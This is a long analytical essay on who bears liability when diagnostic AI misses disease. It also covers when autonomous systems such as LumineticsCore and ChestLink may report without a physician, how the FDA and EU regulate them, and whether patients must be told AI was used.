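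In November the AMA went further and asked for legislation. Under the policy that Bettelheim describes, federal and state law would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Patients would bring claims against manufacturers and vendors instead of suing the physician for malpractice. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required a specific product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted. AI companies would have to disclose their products' limitations and performance, and carry adequate liability insurance. The insurance matters because many of these companies are young, and patients would recover very little from an uninsured company that went bankrupt.

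Much depends on the words "as intended". Most detection software is meant for a radiologist who also examines the images herself. If she accepts the software's marks without doing so, she has not used it as intended, and the protection should not apply. On that reading the policy is quite modest. But the manufacturer writes the statement of intended use, and could require checking so thorough that hardly any working radiologist would comply. A legislature that adopted the AMA's wording would need to define ordinary, competent use, or manufacturers would decide how far physicians are protected.

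The November policy is also in tension with the AMA's insistence that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions. The AMA wants physicians to make the final decisions but avoid liability for some of them. It could answer that a surgeon who implants a pacemaker is in charge of the operation but does not guarantee the device's wiring. This is fair when the fault is in something the physician could not inspect, such as a record the software failed to retrieve. It is less convincing for a nodule on a scan, whether or not the software marked it, because examining the scan is the radiologist's job.

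### A heart-screening case in Alabama

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 2023) shows what can happen when a developer leaves the final decision to doctors. HeartWise licensed a heart-screening programme to clinics. At one clinic, a company called Isaac Health gave patients up to 31 physical tests meant to help detect early signs of heart and blood-vessel disease.

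Joshua Sampson went to the clinic in 2015, when he was 29. His father had died a few months earlier, at 56, of a disease of the heart's right ventricle. After Joshua died, his widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, Isaac Health and two doctors. The trial court granted all of them summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial, and she appealed, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

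The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, quotes a description of how the programme worked. The software generated a report, and a physician used medical judgement to develop a treatment plan from it. HeartWise made sure staff entered the data accurately but did not interpret the report. The clinic's medical staff had "full discretion" over treatment, and the programme was for screening, not diagnosis. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

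This arrangement is close to the World Medical Association's "physician in the loop" rule. The association supports the rule as a protection for patients, but in Alabama much the same division of labour protected the developer. That does not make the rule a bad one, but a rule about who makes the decision can also determine who pays, even if its supporters never intended that.

If doctors in such a case can also show that they reasonably relied on the report, the family gets no compensation from anyone, and the responsibility gap exists in law whatever philosophers conclude about it.

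US law already had a related doctrine, called *learned intermediary*, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. This makes sense for a drug that is dangerous with alcohol, because the doctor can ask whether the patient drinks, but a radiologist can do much less with a warning that software "may miss some nodules".

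One state's decision about one company's licence is weak evidence of where American law is heading. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He also listed remaining difficulties, including proving fault inside an opaque model and dividing responsibility when several companies built it.

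### Who pays for one missed cancer

If a missed cancer costs a patient $1 million in treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the law can allocate that sum in three main ways, with different results.

Under *negligence*, the patient has to show, for each defendant separately, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under *product liability*, in its strict form, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Under *enterprise liability*, one organisation, which in medicine would usually be the hospital, pays for harm arising from the whole activity and then recovers what it can from others. In the ordinary version, she must still show that somebody was careless, but not who.

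| What went wrong | Negligence | Product liability | Enterprise liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumour was so faint that most radiologists would miss it, and the software performed as documented | The patient bears the cost | The patient probably bears the cost | The patient bears the cost, unless the scheme also covers harm without fault |
| An update made the software worse, and the company knew but told nobody | The company pays, and perhaps the hospital if it should have noticed | The company pays | The hospital pays and can try to recover the money from the company |
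| The radiologist overlooked an obvious tumour because the software had not marked it | The radiologist or her employer pays | The patient bears the cost, unless the design encouraged such reliance | The hospital pays |

Strict product liability helps the patient less than its name suggests, because a missed cancer does not prove that the software was defective. Software with 90% sensitivity misses 10 cancers in every 100 even when it works as described. The patient needs evidence that the software fell short of the safety people were entitled to expect, and the company holds most of that evidence.

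Under enterprise liability, the patient does not need to work out who was at fault. England already has a version of this, in which the National Health Service pays when its hospital doctors are negligent, so a patient can claim without choosing between the radiologist and the surgeon. But the hospital may have to pay first for a fault in software it could not inspect, and its chances of recovering the money depend on the contract it signed.

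### The European directive

The European Union has strengthened product liability. Under its 1985 Product Liability Directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The revised directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as Santangelo and colleagues note. Much of the software now in European hospitals will therefore stay under the old rules.

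In missed-cancer cases, the most important change may be to the rules of evidence. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules partly address Hilbert's worry about opaque models.

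The directive also makes companies liable for defects that arise after sale while the product is still under their control, including defects caused by their own updates. A mistake by someone else, such as a radiologist, does not reduce the company's liability to the patient. The company can seek a contribution from that person under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome. Contracts cannot limit this liability towards the injured person, so a European company whose defective software harmed a patient could not defend itself with a licence that left all decisions to doctors. Contracts may still shift the cost between the company and the hospital, the practice the AMA objects to.

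Claims remain hard for patients to prove. A patient with cancer has to show that the defect delayed her diagnosis and that an earlier one would have made a difference, and doctors may reasonably disagree about that. A company can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive doesn't cover the radiologist's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

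### What a careful hospital does

To show that a hospital was negligent, a patient needs some idea of what a reasonable hospital would have done. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has now issued guidance that provides this, together with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes companies. As Palmieri and colleagues describe it, the guidance calls for each hospital to have an AI governance committee, test models on its own patients' data before using them, and keep checking them for bias or declining accuracy. It also calls for hospitals to train staff for each tool, obtain test results from vendors, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to independent bodies.

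The Joint Commission had not made any of this a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. They still expect it to matter in court, because judges and juries can treat guidance from reputable organisations as evidence of reasonable care. A radiologist sued over the faulty update could point out that the hospital was responsible for monitoring such declines, and so reduce or avoid her own liability.

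Many hospitals would struggle to meet the standard. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that a small one could carry out its own bias audit. They cite research that found 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. Courts may take a hospital's resources into account, which would be fairer to the hospital but could leave rural patients with less protection than people who live near a university hospital.

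Having thousands of hospitals test the same product separately is also wasteful. Hospitals can rely on state licensing boards instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. The Coalition has proposed a network of private laboratories to do the testing. The Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it, partly out of concern that a group with so much industry involvement could entrench the dominant vendors. Some local testing would still be necessary, because laboratory tests cannot show how software will perform on a particular hospital's scanners and patients.

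### Objections from incentives, cost and control

Almost everyone in this debate would benefit from their own proposal. The AMA represents the doctors who would otherwise face malpractice claims. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that flaws in "black box" systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but patients, who bear the losses when every other party avoids liability, have no comparable lobby here.

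Critics of the AMA's policy can argue that physicians protected from lawsuits would check less carefully. The danger is real, because a modest loss of care has a large effect. In the example of 10,000 scans, the software missed 10 cancers and a careful radiologist found 8 of them, leaving 2. If this protection made her less thorough on unmarked scans and she found only 4, the number of missed cancers would triple to 6.

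The AMA's defenders can reply that the radiologist would still be liable if she failed to use the software as intended, and that a medical board could still discipline her. English hospital doctors do not normally pay damages themselves, yet few people think this makes them careless about reading scans. Liability can also make a radiologist defer too much to the software. If she expects more trouble for overruling it than for following it, her safest course is to accept every flag, including the 495 false ones. The objection is strong against complete immunity but much weaker against a system that holds her to the standard of a competent radiologist and makes others pay for faults she could not have found.

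Manufacturers may warn that they would have to raise prices or leave the market. How serious this is depends on which missed cancers they would have to pay for. Suppose a company had to pay $500,000 for each of the 2 cancers that both the software and the careful radiologist missed. That is $1 million per 10,000 scans, or $100 a scan, which could easily make the product unaffordable. If it paid only for misses caused by a defect, and those were one in 20, the average cost would be $5 a scan. A workable scheme therefore has to define a defect carefully.

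Insurers would also worry about the size of individual claims. Santangelo and colleagues report that obstetrics accounted for 11% of clinical negligence claims in England in 2025/26 but 55% of their value, because a few very severe injuries can cost more than many minor ones. Software for serious disease could have the same problem. Childhood vaccines offer a precedent for dealing with it. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several vaccine manufacturers out of the US market, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and claimants do not have to prove fault. A small charge on each scan could finance something similar for diagnostic AI, though it would weaken the incentive to improve the software unless companies with worse records paid more.

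Makers also say, with some justification, that they cannot control how people use their products. A hospital may run the software on scans from an unsuitable machine, or a radiologist may treat triage software as if it could rule out cancer. Supporters of this view accept that responsibility should follow control, so in these cases it should fall on the hospital or the radiologist. Some makers of autonomous systems already accept liability for their results, which is easier when no clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient.

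Yet makers control more than this objection implies. They can design software to reject scans from machines they have not tested and to keep a record of what the radiologist saw. They can also foresee much of the misuse. Under the European directive, a product's safety depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use, and it is foreseeable that a radiologist with a long worklist will spend less time on a scan that the software has left unmarked.

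## The view that some diagnoses can be left to the system

Some researchers and companies argue that if a radiologist's long worklist leaves her only a few seconds for an unmarked scan, she should not have to look at it at all for some narrow tasks. Software that had proved accurate at such a task could report the result itself, giving her more time for patients who need her. The medical associations reject this argument, but it is a serious one.

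### What compulsory review costs

A rule that a doctor must read every image protects patients only if there are enough doctors. In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The same article puts the shortage of radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028. If one of those X-rays shows a tumour, the rule has so far only delayed the patient's diagnosis.

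For diabetic retinopathy, the alternative to software is often no examination. The disease usually has no early symptoms, but treatment works best before symptoms appear. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. A family doctor's staff could photograph the retina, but many family doctors would not feel able to interpret the picture. If a physician had to approve every result, the practice would have to send the photograph to a specialist and wait, or ask the family doctor to sign off on a result she cannot judge.

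Supporters add that a doctor's review can make a result worse. They cite studies in which eye specialists, examining the retina through a lens, detected between 33% and 73% of the people with disease. A doctor who recognised only 73% of cases and could overrule the software might reject about a quarter of its correct positive results. That assumption is pessimistic, because reading a photograph is a different task from looking through a lens, and a doctor who knows that the software found something will probably look harder.

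### An eye test without an eye doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised the autonomous eye system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are good enough. If not, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts uses drops to widen the pupils.

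A second algorithm then looks for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these findings to report either that the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, or that the software has not detected it.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report testing the system in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Operators at ten primary care practices photographed the patients' eyes after four hours of training, having never done so before. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. Specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures and scans without knowing the software's answer. The software therefore had to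 match experts who had better images.

The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software does not detect disease | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA. About 27% of positive results (65 of 238) and 4% of negative results (25 of 581) were wrong. These error rates would differ in an ordinary clinic because the researchers deliberately recruited some people at high risk. The software did better on the most dangerous cases, detecting 47 of the 51 people with sight-threatening disease.

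IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the results were final, which removes the most obvious worry. A smaller worry is that 40 patients were missing a complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been about 81%.

After a positive result, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines her before any treatment. The 65 people with false alarms would have had an unnecessary appointment and some anxious days, but no unnecessary treatment. After a negative result, she should have another test in a year. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so the next test can often detect a case the software missed, but errors in diagnosing most other serious diseases would do more harm.

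The more useful evidence since that trial concerns access. In the ACCESS trial, published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an autonomous eye test at their clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. The completion rate was 100% with the test, a result that *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites, but 22% with the referral. Only 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist.

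The benefit of autonomous testing depends on how many people see a specialist after a positive result. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, and that half of the 1,000 go to a specialist for their eye examination. A specialist who never missed a case would find 120. If all 1,000 had the autonomous test instead, it would detect about 209. If 64% of those then saw a specialist, as in ACCESS, about 134 would reach treatment, 14 more than before. If only half did, about 104 would, and the patients as a group would be worse off. The ACCESS participants were aged 8 to 21, below the minimum age of 22 in the FDA's authorisation, so adults may not follow up at the same rate.

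Much of the evidence on accuracy still comes from manufacturers. LumineticsCore's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, also funded *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of the product's handheld version. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival product, and several of the studies' authors belong to the company that makes it. In a broader test in England's public screening programme, another system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes. But results from the seven algorithms that researchers ran on US veterans' images varied so widely that one product's performance is weak evidence of another's.

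LumineticsCore's maker also accepts liability for the system by contract, so the clinic's doctors do not carry it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It probably has limits, since no company would want to pay for a clinic's own mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or forgetting to make a referral. Still, it gives the maker a direct financial reason to keep the system accurate.

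### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in March 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It checks for 75 kinds of abnormality, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. If it finds none, it reports the X-ray as normal. Otherwise, it forwards the image to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* adds that the software must be highly confident before it reports. Before a clinic starts using ChestLink, the company tests it on the clinic's own X-rays.

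Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* points out that ChestLink falls well short of the "fully autonomous" system in Oxipit's marketing, because a radiologist still decides every suspicious case. This restriction makes the product defensible, but it leaves all the unreviewed errors among the patients ChestLink has classified as healthy.

Danish researchers tested the ChestLink software on the X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients, of whom 1,100 had an abnormality. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the software's sensitivity as 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' everyday reports. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The software missed one critical abnormality, a subtle sign of pneumonia.

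The comparison makes the software look better than it is, because ChestLink cleared only 130 of the 1,529 X-rays and left the rest to radiologists. A device that forwarded every image would have had a sensitivity of 100%. Ten of the 130 cleared X-rays were abnormal, a false omission rate of nearly 8%, which is less reassuring than the 99.1% sensitivity. Nine of the ten abnormalities were not critical, and the rate would be lower among healthier patients.

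The saving in this hospital was also small, at under a tenth of X-rays. Oxipit had expected about 30% on average, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, and the share is bound to be higher in clinics where most people are well. Oxipit announced in a press release that, in a Finnish study of primary care patients, ChestLink could remove 36.4% of the normal X-rays without missing a critical finding. In a later Danish study, AI could have reported more than half of all normal X-rays. Its lead researcher, Dr Plesner, told the Radiological Society of North America that hospitals should try the method on incoming patients before anyone recommends wide use.

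One way to do that safely is a silent trial, in which software analyses new X-rays but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a different product at five National Health Service hospital sites.

At the society's 2025 meeting, the radiologist Saurabh Jha compared autonomous reporting to a blood count. *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, by Carey, quotes Jha as saying that pathologists do not re-verify each white-cell count that a machine produces. The comparison is partly fair. Laboratories trust the machine because they regularly test it on samples with known values, and hospitals could test X-ray software in much the same way. But a blood analyser measures a few defined quantities, whereas software that reports a chest X-ray as normal has to rule out every abnormality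 that matters, including those nobody trained it to find. Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter, argued that current models were not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough, and 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed with him.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system built on language models, tries to work out what is wrong with a patient who simply feels ill, which neither ChestLink nor LumineticsCore does. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science comparing it with generalist physicians on simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it identified the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

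The hard cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine. Microsoft's earlier paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains how researchers turned them into step-by-step exercises. The physician or AI starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals only the information requested. If the original doctors never did a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

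This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam because the player has to decide what to find out. MAI-DxO is clearly very good at that, and a version designed to save money still scored 81% on the hard cases. The gap is also too large to dismiss as an accident of scoring.

The system might not do as well in a clinic. The Gatekeeper answers the question it receives, but real patients forget when the pain started, play down their drinking, or answer a different question because they are frightened, and someone has to notice that they look grey. The journal's cases are also deliberately unusual, and each has a known disease to find, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in a person with an ordinary virus. The physicians worked alone, although a generalist faced with such a case would normally call a specialist. A correct diagnosis in a simulation does not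 show that anyone would live longer. Microsoft announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which is a large claim to base on simulated patients.

Evidence closer to practice came in April 2026, when researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency patients' cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected from the records that lupus was causing a patient's symptoms. Even in these real cases, clinicians had already treated the patients and written the notes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently, but it has not given a start date.

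### What has to replace the review

A system that takes on any complaint from any patient fails the first condition for working alone, a *bounded task*. LumineticsCore is limited to one question about one group of people, using a specified type of camera, and can report that the pictures are not good enough. These limits mean it can miss other diseases. In its trial, the software gave a negative result to 6 people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and to 13 with changes that sometimes mean macular degeneration. It was not designed to detect either disease, but an eye doctor might have noticed the signs. Patients therefore need to understand that a clear result is not a full eye examination.

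The software's maker must also be accountable for its diagnoses. A company that sells software on the promise that no doctor needs to check its results cannot then blame a doctor for not checking them.

*Monitoring* is more important without a reviewer to notice a run of odd results, but it is difficult. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest scans, the software cleared 9,415, of which 10 showed cancer. If radiologists re-read 1,000 of the cleared scans at random, they would expect to find about one missed cancer. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, they would expect to find about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Regularly re-running the software on stored scans from, say, 500 patients known to have cancer works better, because the same fall would raise the misses from 50 to 100. This would catch a faulty update but not problems caused by a new scanner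 or a change in the patients, so hospitals also need to track which patients are later found to have cancer.

Finally, there must be a *route to a human*. Under the British proposal for chest X-rays, the doctor who ordered the image could still ask a radiologist to read it. Patients need a route too, especially if they have symptoms. The LumineticsCore trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision or floaters, and anyone with those symptoms should see an eye doctor whatever the software reports. Someone must also be available to see them promptly, because a positive eye test followed by a nine-month wait is not much better than no test.

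### Where the FDA stands on generative AI

LumineticsCore always gives one of a few fixed answers, so regulators can assess it much as they would a blood test. Generative AI, by contrast, can produce any text in reply to any question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper stresses that it is not guidance, even in draft, and that it proposes no change of policy.

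Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's paper in detail, though Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved. The FDA's paper would place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. On this grid, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat without supervision carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The grid includes fully autonomous systems, and the FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk rose.

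Gathering that evidence would resemble the way medicine assesses doctors. A device would first undergo standardised tests of its knowledge, safety and performance in different groups of patients. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would false reassurance. The device would then need clinical confirmation, ranging from tests on past cases and silent trials to studies of new patients. MAI-DxO's published results belong mostly to the first stage.

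The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics strongly favours this because studies before sale can bankrupt a small company and cannot reveal every failure. But the first patients would then bear more of the risk. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its premarket requirements without getting those powers, it could have less evidence both before and after sale.

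The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis idea but wants refinements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing healthcare providers want device makers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). In mid-November the FDA was still weighing whether it needed a new framework. Any framework would also leave gaps because, as Bettelheim points out, the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

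### Who owes the patient an account

Critics object that if no physician reviews the result, nobody owes the patient an account of it. Suppose a man has a negative eye test in March, then has a serious bleed in that eye in November and wants to know what went wrong.

Supporters can reply that several people still have duties to the patient whose disease the software missed. A doctor who orders a blood count is responsible for ordering the right test, telling the patient the result and acting on it, even though she does not recount the cells. The doctor who offered the eye test has the same duties. The maker has to explain why the software missed the disease and compensate him if the system was at fault. A family doctor's signature on the result would have added little, because she could not have read the photograph either.

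This is a good answer if somebody has made the arrangements in advance. The practice has to keep the photographs, the result and the software version so that a specialist can look again. It also has to hear about the bleed, which it may not if the patient goes to a hospital across town. The maker accepts liability in a contract with the clinic, to which the patient is not a party, and he may still have to prove that the product was defective. To meet the objection fully, a maker could promise patients directly that it will investigate every reported miss and tell them what it finds.

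The answer also assumes that the patient is under the care of a medical practice. The objection still holds for someone who asks a chatbot at home what is causing her cough, because she has no doctor who ordered a test and no clinic to go back to.

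## The view that patients must be told and may refuse

The woman with the cough may never learn that software analysed her scan, even if a physician reviews every output and a company accepts liability for the software's errors. People who hold a fourth view argue that she is entitled to know about the software, and perhaps to refuse its use, because the body and the decision are hers. Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate who appears in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, says she isn't against AI but wants patients to help decide whether to use it.

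People often run four claims together here. A patient may claim a right:

- to be told that AI took part in her care
- to receive an explanation of what it contributed
- to refuse it and have a person do the work instead
- to contest a result she believes is wrong.

A hospital can meet the requirement to tell patients about AI with one sentence on a form. Letting them refuse it takes much more work, because someone has to provide a diagnosis without AI. Long before AI existed, patients could contest a diagnosis by asking for a second opinion.

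### What the courts ask doctors to disclose

The leading American case on disclosure is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that warning patients of so slight a risk was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

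The federal appeals court rejected that reasoning. It held that a doctor must disclose *material* risks, those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead. Most courts had instead asked what doctors customarily disclose, which in this court's view let the profession define the patient's right. According to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), US states are now roughly evenly divided between the two tests. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so a CT scan there would probably not require it.

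The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered severe injuries. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. It added that doctors do not fulfil their duty to inform by "bombarding" patients with technical information.

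Both cases concerned a risk of the treatment itself, whereas the use of AI is a fact about how the doctor reached her advice. Under *Montgomery*, working out the options is a matter of professional skill, but discussing them with the patient is not. Reading a scan is mainly part of working out the options. A patient's lawyer could reply that a reading without AI is a reasonable alternative that the patient should be told about. However, the judgment refers to alternative *treatments*, and the same court later left doctors to decide, using their professional judgement, which alternatives are reasonable (*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2023).

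A fact is *material* if a reasonable patient would want to know it before accepting or refusing care. Whether the use of AI is material depends on the decision the patient faces. Few people with a worrying cough would refuse a CT scan because software will help to read it. The software's role can matter more when the decision is about a biopsy. Suppose the software puts the chance that a patient's nodule is cancer at 40%, while the radiologist, without it, would say 5% and suggest another scan in three months. The patient might accept a biopsy at 40% but prefer to wait at 5%. If the hospital recommends the biopsy because of the software, the patient would surely want to know that the radiologist disagreed. If both estimates were 40%, the software's involvement would matter much less to her choice.

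Even a patient who proved that the fact was material would find it hard to win compensation. Under *Canterbury*, she must also show that the undisclosed risk caused harm and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined. If the software and the radiologist both missed her tumour, she would have to argue that she would have refused the software and that the radiologist would then have found the tumour. This could be true if the radiologist was reassured because the software had not marked anything, but it would be difficult to prove.

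### The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, published in the Michigan Law Review, Rodriguez (2026) wants the law to go further. The article opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she discovers that an algorithm had reached that conclusion. Rodriguez argues that the algorithm's judgement was itself a material fact, because patients consent on the assumption that a human has reasoned about their case.

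The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it "crosses from background tool to meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or a treatment decision. It would not require doctors to explain how the software works, let patients veto its use, or require hospitals to offer a human-only pathway. The rule grants only the first of the four claims. A legislature or a hospital could adopt it at little cost because it requires no additional radiologists.

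Rodriguez supports the rule with three situations in which courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as important to patients: when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, and when a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. Cohen describes a case of the first kind, Perna v. Pirozzi (1983). A man with kidney stones had asked for Dr Pirozzi, but Pirozzi was off duty and two of his colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate.

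That case is a weak guide to radiology, because Perna had chosen his surgeon and most patients never choose a radiologist. The outsourced reading is a much closer comparison, since a patient may assume that a specialist in her own hospital examined the scan when the hospital in fact sent it to a company. The comparison with trainees is imperfect because one reason to tell a patient about a trainee is that she can ask for someone else, and the rule would not let her refuse AI. Rodriguez answers that patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care, whether or not they can change it. This argument has some merit, because a patient who knows can at least ask whether the radiologist examined the scan independently, and can seek a second opinion if the reply is unconvincing.

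Deciding what should trigger the rule is harder. Software that drafts the radiologist's report is clearly a participant, software that sharpens the image is clearly background, and software that marks a nodule lies somewhere between. Rodriguez counts sorting the queue and flagging abnormalities among the ways AI guides radiologists' attention. If guiding attention is enough to trigger the rule, nearly every diagnostic imaging product would do so, and the distinction between participant and background would exclude very little.

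A hospital could have the radiologist record her conclusion before she sees the software's marks, and count the software as having participated in the diagnosis if she then changes it. This would be a more precise test, but it would take extra time and cannot work for triage software, which acts before she opens the scan.

### AI as one more tool

Cohen concludes that, under existing US law, a doctor who doesn't mention AI has usually not breached the duty of informed consent. On this view, AI is one more input to a doctor's advice, alongside half-remembered lectures, recent journal articles and the last 30 patients she saw. Patients don't expect her to list all of these. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors also seldom discuss other decision aids, such as machines that interpret heart tracings, although these affect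 treatment too.

One objection is that a doctor can explain a journal article but not a black-box AI. Cohen thinks AI is more like aspirin than a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any patient would want to know if their doctor consulted the toy, but doctors recommend aspirin without explaining how it works because they have good reason to believe that it does. For most drugs, that reason is the regulator's approval, since few doctors have studied the trials themselves. The argument for disclosure is therefore stronger when nobody has properly tested the software.

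Cohen identifies other cases in which not telling patients is legally riskier. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks may well be liable. The case for disclosure is also stronger if doctors adopt the software's recommendations almost automatically, or if a hospital bought it to save money rather than to improve care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took a similar view of the law, telling Medical Economics (2025) that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though she sees strong ethical arguments for it.

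Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025), in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, draw on Swiss law and medical ethics to reach much the same position. They would not require doctors to mention software that only supports their decisions, but they would require specific consent when AI makes the decision or when the hospital sends patient data to an outside company. For example, they would require consent for software that examines a normal heart tracing and predicts that the patient will develop an irregular heartbeat. The doctor has never seen the irregular rhythm and cannot check the prediction, yet acting on it could mean lifelong blood thinners, which increase the risk of bleeding.

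That example suggests a better dividing line than the size of AI's contribution, namely whether the radiologist can check the software's output. She can look at a marked nodule and judge it for herself, so the software does resemble a tool there. She cannot check a score that predicts cancer from a scan on which she sees nothing wrong. The patient is then relying directly on the software, and her doctor should tell her so. The line is not perfect, because a radiologist who could check a mark may not have the time.

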